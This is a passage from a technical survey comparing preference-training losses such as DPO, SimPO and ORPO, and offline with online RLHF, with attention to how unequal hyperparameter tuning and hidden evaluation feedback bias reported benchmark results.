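SimPO also has a setting that DPO lacks, the margin γ. With γ fixed at zero, SimPO's AlpacaEval score on Mistral Base falls from 21.5% to 16.8%, so γ accounts for 4.7 of the 6.4 points by which it beat DPO. On Mistral Instruct, γ accounts for only 1.2 of 5.3 points. This gain may be real, since the margin is part of the method, but a team can't choose γ from the fixed pairs. When Meng and colleagues raised γ, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the AlpacaEval win rate rose and then fell.

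The SimPO paper doesn't mention using separate prompts to choose the settings, and it plots the effects of β and γ on AlpacaEval 2 itself. The best score for each loss is therefore probably due in part to luck. In Chatbot Arena, which was not part of the search, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model rose from 36th to 25th place after SimPO training, so human voters noticed an improvement on their own prompts. However, that result compares SimPO only with the starting model, not with DPO.

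### Peak scores after a wider search

Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same public datasets as the Base runs, with a slightly newer Llama model, and tried values of β for DPO down to 0.001. Their eight losses fall into two types, pairwise and pointwise, which differ in how they use the two responses. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Loss | Type | Configurations tried | Arena-Hard win rate |
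|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 13.5 |

Under equal tuning, SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, and the confidence intervals overlap. In the original SimPO paper, the lead was 7.5 points for Llama 3 Base. DPO scores about 3 points higher than in that paper, and SimPO about 2 points lower. The models and training details differ, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, but the change is consistent with the original DPO baseline having been undertuned.

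The researchers conclude that after tuning, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse. The results support a slightly weaker claim, because SimPO and ORPO both score higher than DPO and the experiment can't establish whether those leads are real. On Mistral 7B, the top method also depended on the benchmark, with SimPO best on Arena-Hard and IPO best on AlpacaEval 2.

The searches weren't equal either. SimPO had only seven configurations on the 8-billion-parameter model because the researchers took its learning rate and its ratio of γ to β from earlier work. They kept the ratio at 0.5, following Meng and colleagues, who had already tuned SimPO on the same datasets at the same scale, so SimPO's real evaluation budget includes that earlier search.

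Gorbatovski and colleagues chose learning rates by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which they also report as a main result. Their Arena-Hard scores are therefore better evidence. Arena-Hard uses different prompts, so a chance fit to AlpacaEval's prompts doesn't raise those scores, although a bias shared by the two benchmarks' judges still could.

Some of the older differences came from the training pipeline. The original ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Trained that way on UltraFeedback, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Trained with a separate SFT stage and then only ORPO's preference term, it reached 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. A paper that compared DPO with the original ORPO could have reported a gap of almost 9 points and attributed it to the loss.

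Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with a different model and judge in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety and helpfulness preferences using DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio in the loss by the length of the response. A reward model scored the trained models' answers to prompts from a separate dataset.

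The comparison covered five values of β for DPO, six for LN-DPO, and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, each with the same choices of learning rate and number of epochs. SimPO therefore had almost five times as many configurations as DPO. The best models from the three methods performed nearly equally. SimPO's average reward was 2.7% higher than DPO's, and LN-DPO's was 0.3% higher than DPO's. Head to head, the best SimPO model won 51.1% of the time against the best DPO model and lost 47.5%. SimPO's answers were also 23% shorter than DPO's on average, which is an advantage if readers prefer brevity.

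Ahrabian and colleagues trained several SFT models and used their scores on the test prompts to choose the starting point for preference training, so they had no untouched test set. They started from the same model for all three losses, so the choice doesn't obviously favor any of them, but the absolute scores may be too high.

Such comparisons are rare partly because they require a lot of compute. This one took roughly 86,000 GPU hours for a single model and three losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU hours (651 GPU-days) for all their experiments.

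The largest comparison by number of runs, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), is only partly about offline training. It tested 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in more than 3,500 runs. For most algorithms, it searched three values of each of three settings. Its version of DPO is online because it collects new preferences during training.

Their results still help in choosing a loss. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, DPO beat the SFT model on 69% of prompts in both summarization and dialogue. IPO tied with DPO on summarization but reached only 51% on dialogue. None of the other preference losses (KTO, SLiC, EXO, GPO and DRO) matched DPO on either task. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 points, and the researchers estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time, so small differences mean little.

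They filtered runs by reward and by overlap with reference texts, then used the larger judge for the final win rates. This is sounder than selecting runs and reporting results on the same score, because a model that exploits the selection measures gets a high win rate only if the judge also prefers its outputs.

### The difference that remains

The clearest pattern in Gorbatovski and colleagues' table is the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down independently.

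ORPO and ASFT show the contrast well, because both use the same score r, the log-odds of a response. After the researchers removed the SFT terms and added β, the two losses were

ORPO (pairwise) = −log σ( β · r(a) − β · r(b) )

ASFT (pointwise) = −log σ( β · r(a) ) − log σ( −β · r(b) ).

Suppose β is 1, r(a) is 1 and r(b) is −1. The pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 0.63. Raising both scores by 2, to 3 and 1, leaves the ranking and the pairwise loss unchanged, but increases the pointwise loss to 1.36. Pointwise training would therefore tend to reverse the shift.

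Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses waste model capacity. Some prompts in a dataset have higher scores than others across all responses, and a pointwise loss makes the model correct for these prompt-level shifts when it could be learning to rank harder pairs. If so, the type of loss should matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can't make the corrections on very hard ones.

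The results fit this account but don't prove it. With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both benchmarks. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a complete separation in the predicted direction would arise by chance 1.4% of the time. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the differences were small and mixed. On Reddit summaries, a fairly easy task for that model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and the best loss was pointwise.

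On the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pointwise losses had 112 configurations in total and the four pairwise losses had 67, so unequal tuning can't explain why the pairwise losses scored higher. Each pairwise loss's three best AlpacaEval scores also had a higher average than any pointwise loss's three best, so a single lucky run can't explain the gap either. On mathematics problems with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, where no language model judges the answers, pairwise losses did as well as pointwise ones or better.

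This finding gives little support to the many proposed replacements for DPO, which is already a pairwise loss, but it does help predict which of them will be worse.

### Twenty losses at default settings

Many users train with the settings a paper or software library suggests and never run a sweep. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested DPO and 19 variants under these conditions. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each loss, using preference pairs for grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Li then measured accuracy on 1,319 other problems, using a program to check the answers.

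DPO averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, and SimPO came last with 38.2%. Testing 19 variants makes it more likely that at least one will appear better than DPO by chance, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. No variant was significantly better than DPO by this standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

The lack of a significant winner is weaker evidence against the variants than it may seem. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. With five runs per loss and a significance threshold of 0.26%, a variant would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to count as significantly better. ORPO's 4.1-point lead fell short of this, but a true gain of that size would be well worth having.

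The five runs may not have been independent either. A software bug gave runs with different seeds the same data order, and for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Li fixed the bug and retrained four of the preference losses with three seeds each. SimPO remained well behind the others, at 38.7% compared with 49.1% for DPO.

SimPO's poor result is probably due more to its settings than to the loss. Li ran it with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. The loss reaches its target margin when the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by γ/β. At Li's settings, γ/β is 5, so the chosen response's tokens have to be about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's, in a geometric average. At the settings that worked best on Llama 3 Base in the original paper, γ/β is 0.5,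 and the tokens need to be only 1.6 times as probable. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for a 3-billion-parameter model, it tied with DPO on summarization, 91.6% to 91.2%.

At 7 billion parameters, the order in Li's experiments reversed. SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%, IPO with 81.4% and KTO with 80.2%. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA and full training differed little in a check at 3 billion parameters, so Li attributes the reversal to model size.

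But SimPO's first place depends on the scoring rule. The main results count an answer only if it follows the required format. Under a more flexible rule, SimPO scores 81.0%, behind DPO at 85.0% and also behind IPO and KTO. Its lead under the strict rule is only 2 points, from what amounts to a single training run per loss. The 7-billion-parameter results are better evidence that SimPO taught the model to format its answers than that it became the best loss.

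The differences nearly disappeared on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The five methods Li tested there scored within 0.54 points of one another at 1.5 billion parameters, and SimPO rose from last place to second.

In the experiments described earlier, tuning β alone added more than 8 points to ASFT's AlpacaEval score, which makes it hard to accept Li's argument that tuning each variant would be unlikely to change the conclusion. The study does show that a user should expect little from swapping one loss for another without tuning the new one, but it can't show which loss would be best after a proper search.

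### What papers report about their searches

Readers can judge a comparison only if the paper describes the hyperparameter search for both methods. Meng and colleagues list the values they tried for every loss, so readers can find the gap in their DPO grid. Ahrabian and colleagues complain that authors commonly tune their own method and compare its best run with a baseline at default settings.

Spangher and colleagues describe their tuning in detail, but the description is incomplete. They report trying learning rates of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, yet several of their best settings use 5 × 10⁻⁷. Some runs must have used values outside the stated grid, and a reader can't tell how many runs did or which algorithms they tested.

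Copying baseline scores from an earlier paper hides another part of the tuning search. Meng and colleagues encourage others to adopt their training setups, which makes it easy to add a row for a new method to their table. Anyone who adds a row this way compares a newly tuned loss with a DPO baseline whose tuning included no β below 0.01.

New papers still report large gains. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) adjusts the DPO loss for how strongly annotators preferred one response and how uncertain the judgments on each prompt seem to be. The length-normalized version, trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wins 68.0% of comparisons with a matched DPO model on 400 prompts and 65.3% on a set of 800. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it reaches a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, against 16.4% for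 DPO and 15.3% for SimPO.

With 400 prompts, the first win rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance in the selection of prompts can't explain why it is 18 points above 50%. But the standard error doesn't reflect how the two models were chosen, and would be the same whether the researchers had trained only those two or picked each from 50.

The new method also uses the strength of each preference, which the DPO loss ignores, and needs five auxiliary models to estimate the uncertainty for each prompt. Some of its lead may come from the extra labels. SimPO ranked behind DPO in this comparison after leading in all four of its original setups, which is another sign that the ranking of losses depends on who runs the experiment.

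### When easier tuning is a merit

Peak performance is arguably the wrong standard for comparing losses. If two losses can reach the same score but one does so with almost any reasonable settings, most teams should choose that one. Because it needs less tuning, it also needs fewer judged samples, which makes it closer to offline in practice.

Ahrabian and colleagues found some support for this. They compared the three losses again using the run at the 75th percentile of each loss's grid, and DPO's win rate against SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3%. They call DPO's decline sharp and say it shows a practical flaw in comparing only the best runs. SimPO and LN-DPO also averaged higher scores than DPO across the whole grid.

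However, the percentile depends on the grid as well as the loss. The largest β was 50 times the smallest for DPO, but only 2.5 times for SimPO. The researchers say they widened each range until performance leveled off or became very unstable. Many of their DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model, as one would expect at a large β, which penalizes movement away from that model. Without the two largest values of β, DPO might have looked considerably more robust.

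*SimPER* (2025) takes the idea further with a loss that has no hyperparameters of its own. It reports that SimPO's MT-Bench scores vary greatly with γ and that the new loss beats SimPO across a range of models. MT-Bench is a poor test for this, since Meng and colleagues found that it barely separates methods and that small differences on it may be random. Users would still have to choose a learning rate and a stopping point, but removing γ eliminates one choice that requires judged samples.

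The measure that would reward easy tuning is the expected best score after a given number of runs, which Kurenkov and Kolesnikov used for offline reinforcement learning. Take two invented losses whose scores follow bell curves across configurations. The sensitive one averages 18% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the robust one averages 20% with a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring noise in the benchmark, a team can expect these scores:

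| Configurations tried | Sensitive loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| 12 | 24.5 | 23.3 |
| 48 | 26.9 | 24.5 |

The robust loss is better for a team that can judge only one to three models, and the sensitive loss is better for a team that can judge a dozen. Reporting only the best of 48 runs would hide the robust loss's advantage. A paper that gave the sensitive loss 48 runs and the robust loss 12 would report a 3.6-point lead for the sensitive loss, but that lead is only 2.4 points when both get 48 runs.

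Such a comparison also needs Jackson and colleagues' rule that each setting has a fixed search range. Otherwise, researchers could make any loss look robust by searching only near values that already worked. Even a default value may come from a large private sweep. Using the same ranges on a new model and dataset would test whether a loss is really easy to tune. Mahadik and colleagues found that good DPO settings transfer poorly, which suggests that this test would be hard to pass.

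## Offline and online training compared once tuning is counted

Equal tuning is harder to define when one of the methods is online. Offline training uses judged samples only while someone chooses the settings, but online training also uses them in every weight update. When a paper reports that an offline method has caught up with online training, a skeptic could argue as follows:

1. Teams choose their offline runs by judging samples from the trained models.
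2. Choosing runs this way raises their scores.
3. Published scores for offline methods therefore depend partly on feedback about the models' own outputs.
4. So when an offline method matches an online one, the match is partly due to online feedback.

How strong this argument is depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer. A team that can't judge any samples needs to know how offline training performs without selection. For that team, the score of any selected run is too high. But most papers ask which kind of training works better when someone tunes both, and online runs have learning rates, penalties and stopping points too. The reported gap is

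(typical online score + G_online) − (typical offline score + G_offline),

where G is the amount that selection adds to each side's score. If the two gains are equal, they cancel. The skeptic therefore needs another premise, that the offline side gained more from selection, for example because it had a larger evaluation budget. With the spread and noise of the earlier 24-run example, the best of 18 runs scores about 4.5 points above an average run. If only the offline side had that search, the reported gap would be about 4.5 points too small.

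A difference of this size would have mattered in early comparisons. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved some scores by up to 8%. A modest tuning sweep of either method could create or hide a lead of one or two points.

### One online configuration against an offline sweep

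The missing premise holds most clearly for Tang and colleagues, who searched far more settings for offline training than for online training. They compared the two on four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and Chatbot Arena votes. They used their golden preference model to judge the results.

They plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model. Comparing models at the same divergence rules out the possibility that a method scores higher only because its settings let the model move further from its starting point. Win rates for both online and offline training rose at first and then fell as the divergence grew. At the same divergence, the online models generally had higher win rates, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization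 and helpfulness than for the other two.

All the online results came from one configuration, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a β of 0.1 and 4,000 steps. For offline training, the researchers pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. The golden model's evaluations therefore determined which of these runs gave the best offline result at any divergence. The online run had learned only from a smaller, less accurate proxy for the golden model.

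The larger search also gave offline training more chances to score well by luck. A win rate measured on 2,048 prompts has a standard error of at most 1.1 points, so the best of 18 equally good runs could look up to 2 points better than it was. Online training still won, so the unequal tuning in this experiment probably made its lead look smaller than equal searches would have.

However, Tang and colleagues adapted the online configuration from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarization task, so the online side's true evaluation budget was larger than one. Inherited tuning could explain part of the large lead on summarization. It is a weaker explanation for the large lead on helpfulness, because the researchers did not tune the online run for that task.

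The offline grid also included no β below 0.1. In other experiments, much smaller values worked best for DPO, although they aren't directly comparable because this experiment used the IPO loss. A wider search might have found a better offline model. But the offline runs had already moved far enough from the SFT model for their win rates to fall, so weaker regularization alone seems unlikely to have closed the gap.

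### Training offline on an online run's data

Tang and colleagues trained offline models, in a random order, on the pairs they had saved from an online run. This let the offline models learn from all the judged samples that the online run had collected, which is far more feedback than any ordinary sweep would give them.

On most datasets, the shuffled data barely helped, and the offline models still performed much worse than the online one. The researchers had again pooled runs with different learning rates and values of β, so the offline models had both the online run's data and a selection step. On Chatbot Arena, however, training on the shuffled data came much closer to online performance.

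With the original order, the offline run would repeat the online run's updates, so the shuffling must have caused the loss. After shuffling, the model may train on late responses before it would write anything like them, and on early responses after it has stopped writing them. As the researchers increased the amount of shuffling, performance held steady at first and then fell sharply, which suggests that responses need to come from a recent version of the model, but not necessarily the current one.

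Training on better responses didn't solve the problem either. The researchers sampled both sides of each pair from the final online model, had the golden model label them, and trained offline on the result. The trained models improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though the online model was much better. Pairs that included at least one response from the SFT model worked better. Offline training seems to require data close to the model's own outputs, at least at the start.

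These results depend on the loss. With a simpler loss called Best-of-2, which makes the winning response more probable and ignores the losing one, training on shuffled data roughly matched online training. Model size may also matter. When the researchers trained models with 16 times as many parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank considerably on two of the three tasks they compared. The gap between ordinary offline training and online training shrank more slowly.

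The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that selection could make offline training equivalent to online training in general. Even with about 128,000 judged pairs from an online run, the offline runs did worse than online training on most tasks with the IPO loss. A sweep that returns only one average score per model provides much less information.

### The same settings for both sides

Researchers can avoid tuning one method more than the other by giving offline and online training the same settings. Lanchantin and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using one learning rate throughout and, within each task, the same β for every version of DPO. They also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an online method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

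| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new samples every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
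| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The first two columns are accuracies on mathematics problems, and the AlpacaEval columns are length-controlled win rates. Online DPO leads offline DPO by 3 to 5 points in mathematics and by 12 to 30 points in instruction following, depending on the benchmark and judge. The semi-online version nearly matches the fully online one on most measures. Refreshing the samples only every 100 updates gave 58.9% on Math500, slightly above the fully online result.

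There is no sign that the offline results here were selected more heavily than the online ones. The researchers chose instruction-following checkpoints the same way for every method, and they don't report a separate search for offline training.

But using the same settings doesn't guarantee equal tuning, for the same reason that one value of β can suit one loss and ruin another. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for offline DPO and half that for online DPO. If the best values differ in this way, a shared value favors one side. Lanchantin and colleagues describe adjusting the optimizer because DPO training often became unstable, but they don't say which versions of DPO they used to choose those adjustments. The advantage they report for online training could therefore be somewhat too large.

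A bigger problem is that the online and offline models received very different amounts of judged data. The instruction-following runs used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, with 32 prompts per step, or 48 passes through the prompts. The online model wrote new responses on every pass, for up to 48,000 pairs. If the offline model had one pair per prompt, it saw the same 1,000 pairs on every pass. Some of the 30-point lead on AlpacaEval probably reflects this difference in data, which an offline team could have reduced by collecting pairs for more prompts.

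Better tuning could plausibly have removed much of the mathematics gap, since the real gain in the 24-run example was about 3 points. It is much less likely to have removed the AlpacaEval gap of 22 to 30 points, because even ASFT gained only about 8 points on that benchmark from tuning β.

### Default settings and a lopsided search

Li compared offline and online training without tuning the methods individually. On grade-school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% with SGRPO, an online method based on GRPO, and 49.1% with DPO, which is offline. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO scored lower than DPO (32.5% versus 34.0%) despite costing 46 times as much to run.

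Li attributes the reversal to the larger model writing enough correct solutions to learn from. A model that rarely solves a problem gets little useful feedback from its own attempts. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31% of the problems and the smaller one solved 20%.

Nobody picked the offline run from a sweep, so hidden feedback can't have narrowed the gap in this experiment. But the 8.9-point gap depends heavily on which methods are compared. Li tested three online losses with default settings, and SGRPO scored highest. The other two scored 39.6% and 5.2% at the same model size, so choosing the best of the three helped the online side. SGRPO's lead falls to 5.8 points against IPO, the best offline preference loss in the same comparison (52.2%), and to 3.6 points against SFT on correct solutions (54.4%).

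The lead also disappeared on the harder MATH problems, where SGRPO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. All these models had trained on grade-school problems, so online training seems to have improved performance on those problems and their answer format, but not broader mathematical ability. Li did not train the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models online, so it isn't known whether the lead would have grown with model size.

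The Apertus 1.5 project is closer to the skeptic's scenario, since it tried 82 offline DPO configurations but only three purely online ones. If its runs had the same spread and noise as the 24-run example, selection would add about 6.1 points to the best offline score and 2.1 to the best online score, a difference of 4 points. The two sets of runs started from different models, so their scores aren't a clean comparison of offline and online training.

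*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the Apertus 1.5 technical report, describes final recipes that use DPO on online pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and on both offline and online pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team kept online data in both recipes even though its search on the offline side was much larger.

### What selection cannot replace

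Two theories help explain why selecting among a few offline runs may not do the work of fresh samples. One of them concerns coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the responses that a trained model might write. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to be sure of finding the best model. If μ(y) is the probability of response y in the process that produced the dataset, then for every model π that training might reach, the ratio

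π(y) / μ(y)

must stay below a fixed limit for every response. A response that never appears in the data breaks this condition as soon as some model can write it. Online training with a KL penalty needs a weaker condition, which covers only models close to the reference, because the penalty keeps the model from moving far away.

The toy case with responses A, B and C shows why the penalty helps. Two trained models had the same DPO loss, but one still wrote the unseen response C half the time while the other wrote it 95% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.17 and 0.51, so a training method that measures this divergence can distinguish them, which is impossible from the recorded pair alone. Estimating the divergence takes no judge, so part of the benefit of online training may not require new verdicts. Song and colleagues apply this idea in a hybrid method that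 takes its preferences from a fixed dataset and uses fresh, unlabeled samples for the KL penalty.

A larger invented example shows the limits of selection. Suppose offline training makes a model drift toward unseen answers on 100 kinds of prompts, and in each run the new answer for each kind has an independent 50% chance of being bad. An average run then gives bad answers on 50 kinds, with a standard deviation of 5. A perfectly accurate judge who picks the best of 24 runs would find one with about 40. A team would need more than 10¹⁶ runs to have a reasonable chance of finding one with ten or fewer.

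An online run samples answers to all 100 kinds of prompts, and the judge can mark down each bad answer separately. The run needs useful feedback on each kind of prompt, but it doesn't require training an astronomical number of models.

Selection works much better when the faults have a common cause. If a poor value of β is responsible for most of the 100 bad habits, changing that one setting can fix them together. This is how tuning β alone could improve ASFT so much. Hidden feedback should therefore be good at correcting faults that affect a whole run but do little for mistakes on particular prompts.

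Coverage doesn't fully explain the difference between offline and online training. With the IPO loss, the offline models in the shuffling experiment did worse than the online model on most datasets, even though they had the same coverage. The result with the Best-of-2 loss fits the theory better.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, starting from a puzzle about standard RLHF. In principle, online training has no more information about what people prefer than DPO does, because the reward model learns from the same preference pairs and sampling from the language model adds no preference information.

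Their answer is that recognizing a good response can be easier to learn than writing one. A fairly simple reward model may capture what can be learned from the preference pairs. Online training then searches only among language models that score well under some simple reward model, a much smaller set than offline training could reach. If writing a good response is no harder to learn than recognizing one, the advantage of online training should shrink.

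Consistent with this account, Tang and colleagues report that their proxy preference model classified about 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline language models of the same size peaked at about 70%. The proxy has an advantage because it takes both responses as input together, whereas the language model scores each one separately. The proxy's accuracy also fell as the online model moved away from the original data, so the online run was learning from increasingly unreliable feedback.

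In a sweep, the judge picks the best finished model but doesn't affect how any of the candidates is trained. If none of them writes well, a better judge can only pick the least bad one. Online training can use the same judge's feedback to train a model that wasn't among the candidates.

### Offline runs that catch up

The best case for offline training is that researchers may have used the wrong loss or the wrong data, and that better choices make fresh samples unnecessary. Liu and colleagues took this approach. Their theory draws on research into how people misjudge probabilities, but the method itself consists of two changes to a loss such as DPO:

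1. Every k steps, replace the reference model with the copy of the trained model from just before the latest update.
2. For each token, limit the ratio between its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model to a range of 0.22 to 4.48.

They call the result the humanline version of the loss. Most of the improvement comes from moving the reference, and the rest comes from limiting the ratios. Neither change requires new samples.

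The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, GRPO and KTO, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with DPO. GPT-4.1 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell shows the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate.

| Model and loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 18.1 / 16.1 | 24.8 / 20.2 | 25.0 / 23.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, KTO | 17.4 / 14.1 | 22.2 / 14.7 | 22.5 / 19.5 |
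| Llama 3 8B, GRPO | 15.5 / 12.6 | 25.2 / 18.1 | 25.1 / 18.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, DPO | 56.6 / 45.2 | 67.5 / 61.4 | 66.5 / 74.2 |

By length-controlled win rate, offline training with the new humanline losses matches online training in every row. By raw win rate, online training is ahead by 0.7 to 4.8 points with Llama and by 12.8 points with Gemma. With Llama, the humanline models wrote shorter answers than the online ones, which explains at least some of the difference. The claim of parity therefore depends on the length correction, which has agreed with human voters better than raw win rate has but is still imperfect.

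The offline data were unusually favorable in the main Llama experiments. A separate copy of the starting model wrote the responses, so the pairs were on-policy at the start of the run, and the same reward model labeled the offline and online data. But the result still held when Liu and colleagues used responses from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model instead, with humanline DPO reaching a length-controlled win rate of 26.3%.

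Liu and colleagues report that the larger Gemma model scored 67.5% when trained on responses from the smaller Gemma model, but only 56.3% when trained on Llama's responses. The lower score is about 10 points below online training. A team that tried both datasets and kept the better one would gain 11 points from a single comparison.

The researchers also found a way to anticipate it without a judge, because responses to which the starting model assigns very low probability make poor training data. When they divided the pairs into quarters by average token probability, training on the lowest quarter gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. Like the finding that pairs with SFT responses work better, this suggests that offline data should be close to what the model already writes.

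Evaluation feedback also informed the method's settings, because the researchers compared five ranges for the probability ratios on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark they also used for their main results. The scores ran from 22.6% to 24.8%, and the reported DPO model had the highest. The average was 23.8%, about 1.2 points behind online DPO. The choice of range can therefore explain very little of the 6.7-point improvement over ordinary offline DPO.

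Other choices are harder to count. Liu and colleagues changed the limit on gradient size by a factor of up to 40 between versions of the same loss. They also chose how often to update the reference model. In their mathematics experiments, training collapsed when they updated it at every step, but intervals of 12 to 24 steps worked. They tuned online training too, and found that it did best with new samples every 32 steps. Hidden feedback may have contributed to the humanline results, but there is no clear evidence that offline training received more of it than online training did.

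Offline training was also faster. Online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as ordinary offline GRPO and about six times as long as the humanline version. Even if online training kept a small lead after equal tuning, a team with limited computing power might reasonably choose offline training.

### An offline research agent

*OffSeeker* argues for offline training mainly on the basis of cost. The paper describes an 8-billion-parameter agent trained to answer questions by searching the web. It estimates that 50 steps of online GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, with each step taking 20 to 30 minutes. The final model was trained with SFT and DPO, with no online weight updates.

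OffSeeker was trained offline, while WebExplorer-8B was trained with online reinforcement learning. Each agent scores higher than the other on three of six benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, OffSeeker leads 51.5% to 47.6%. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it trails 26.6% to 31.8%. The two agents also learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of online training.

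Gains within each project are more informative, because they compare the same model's scores before and after training. DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points to OffSeeker's SFT model. Online training added 6.7 to 15.8 points to WebSailor-v2, a larger agent, on the four benchmarks with both scores. It changed the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive agent's scores by between −0.6 and +3.0 points. OffSeeker's SFT model already scored 47.6% on GAIA before DPO, so much of OffSeeker's success comes from the SFT data.

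The process also used feedback before DPO began, when a language model scored the SFT model's attempts for logic, accuracy and overall quality. Because each task supplied at most four pairs from four attempts, the 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000 scored attempts. That many attempts would have cost about $140 in search fees at the search rate seen in the GRPO experiment, or $315 at the 15 searches per task that the authors assume elsewhere. The authors list the search cost of training as zero, which is true of the weight updates but leaves out this earlier stage.

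These attempts are openly part of the dataset, but the choice of settings may involve hidden feedback. OffSeeker reports choosing every hyperparameter by grid search, without giving the number of runs or the scores used to select the settings. The final model comes from step 200 of DPO, although the paper describes training for a single pass, which would take only about 41 steps with 21,000 pairs and a batch size of 512. Readers therefore can't work out OffSeeker's evaluation budget or how much selection contributed to its scores.

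### The direction and size of the bias

The skeptic's missing premise holds in some comparisons and fails in others:

| Comparison | Choices on the offline side | Choices on the online side | Result | Likely effect of unequal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 18 possible combinations of settings | One configuration, tuned earlier on one task | Online ahead on four datasets | Online lead too small |
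| Lanchantin and colleagues | Shared settings, best checkpoint for instruction following | The same | Online ahead by 3 to 30 points | Unclear, perhaps too large |
| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | Default settings | Default settings, best of three losses | Online ahead of DPO by 8.9 points | Online lead too large |
| Liu and colleagues | Ratio limits, reference updates, gradient limits | Sampling interval, gradient limits | About equal after length correction | Small or unclear |
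| *OffSeeker* | Grid search of unknown size | Other teams' choices | Each ahead on three benchmarks | Unknown |

Selecting an offline run by judging its outputs raises the offline score on average. A published comparison that uses such a run therefore makes purely offline training look closer to online training than it is for a team that can't judge any samples. How much closer depends on the defaults the team would have used.

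When a team can tune both methods, hidden feedback makes the online lead look too small if the offline method had the larger tuning search, and too large if the online method did. Online training still came out ahead in the experiment where tuning most clearly favored offline training, so it is unlikely that unequal tuning created the online advantage in general, although it may have changed its size.

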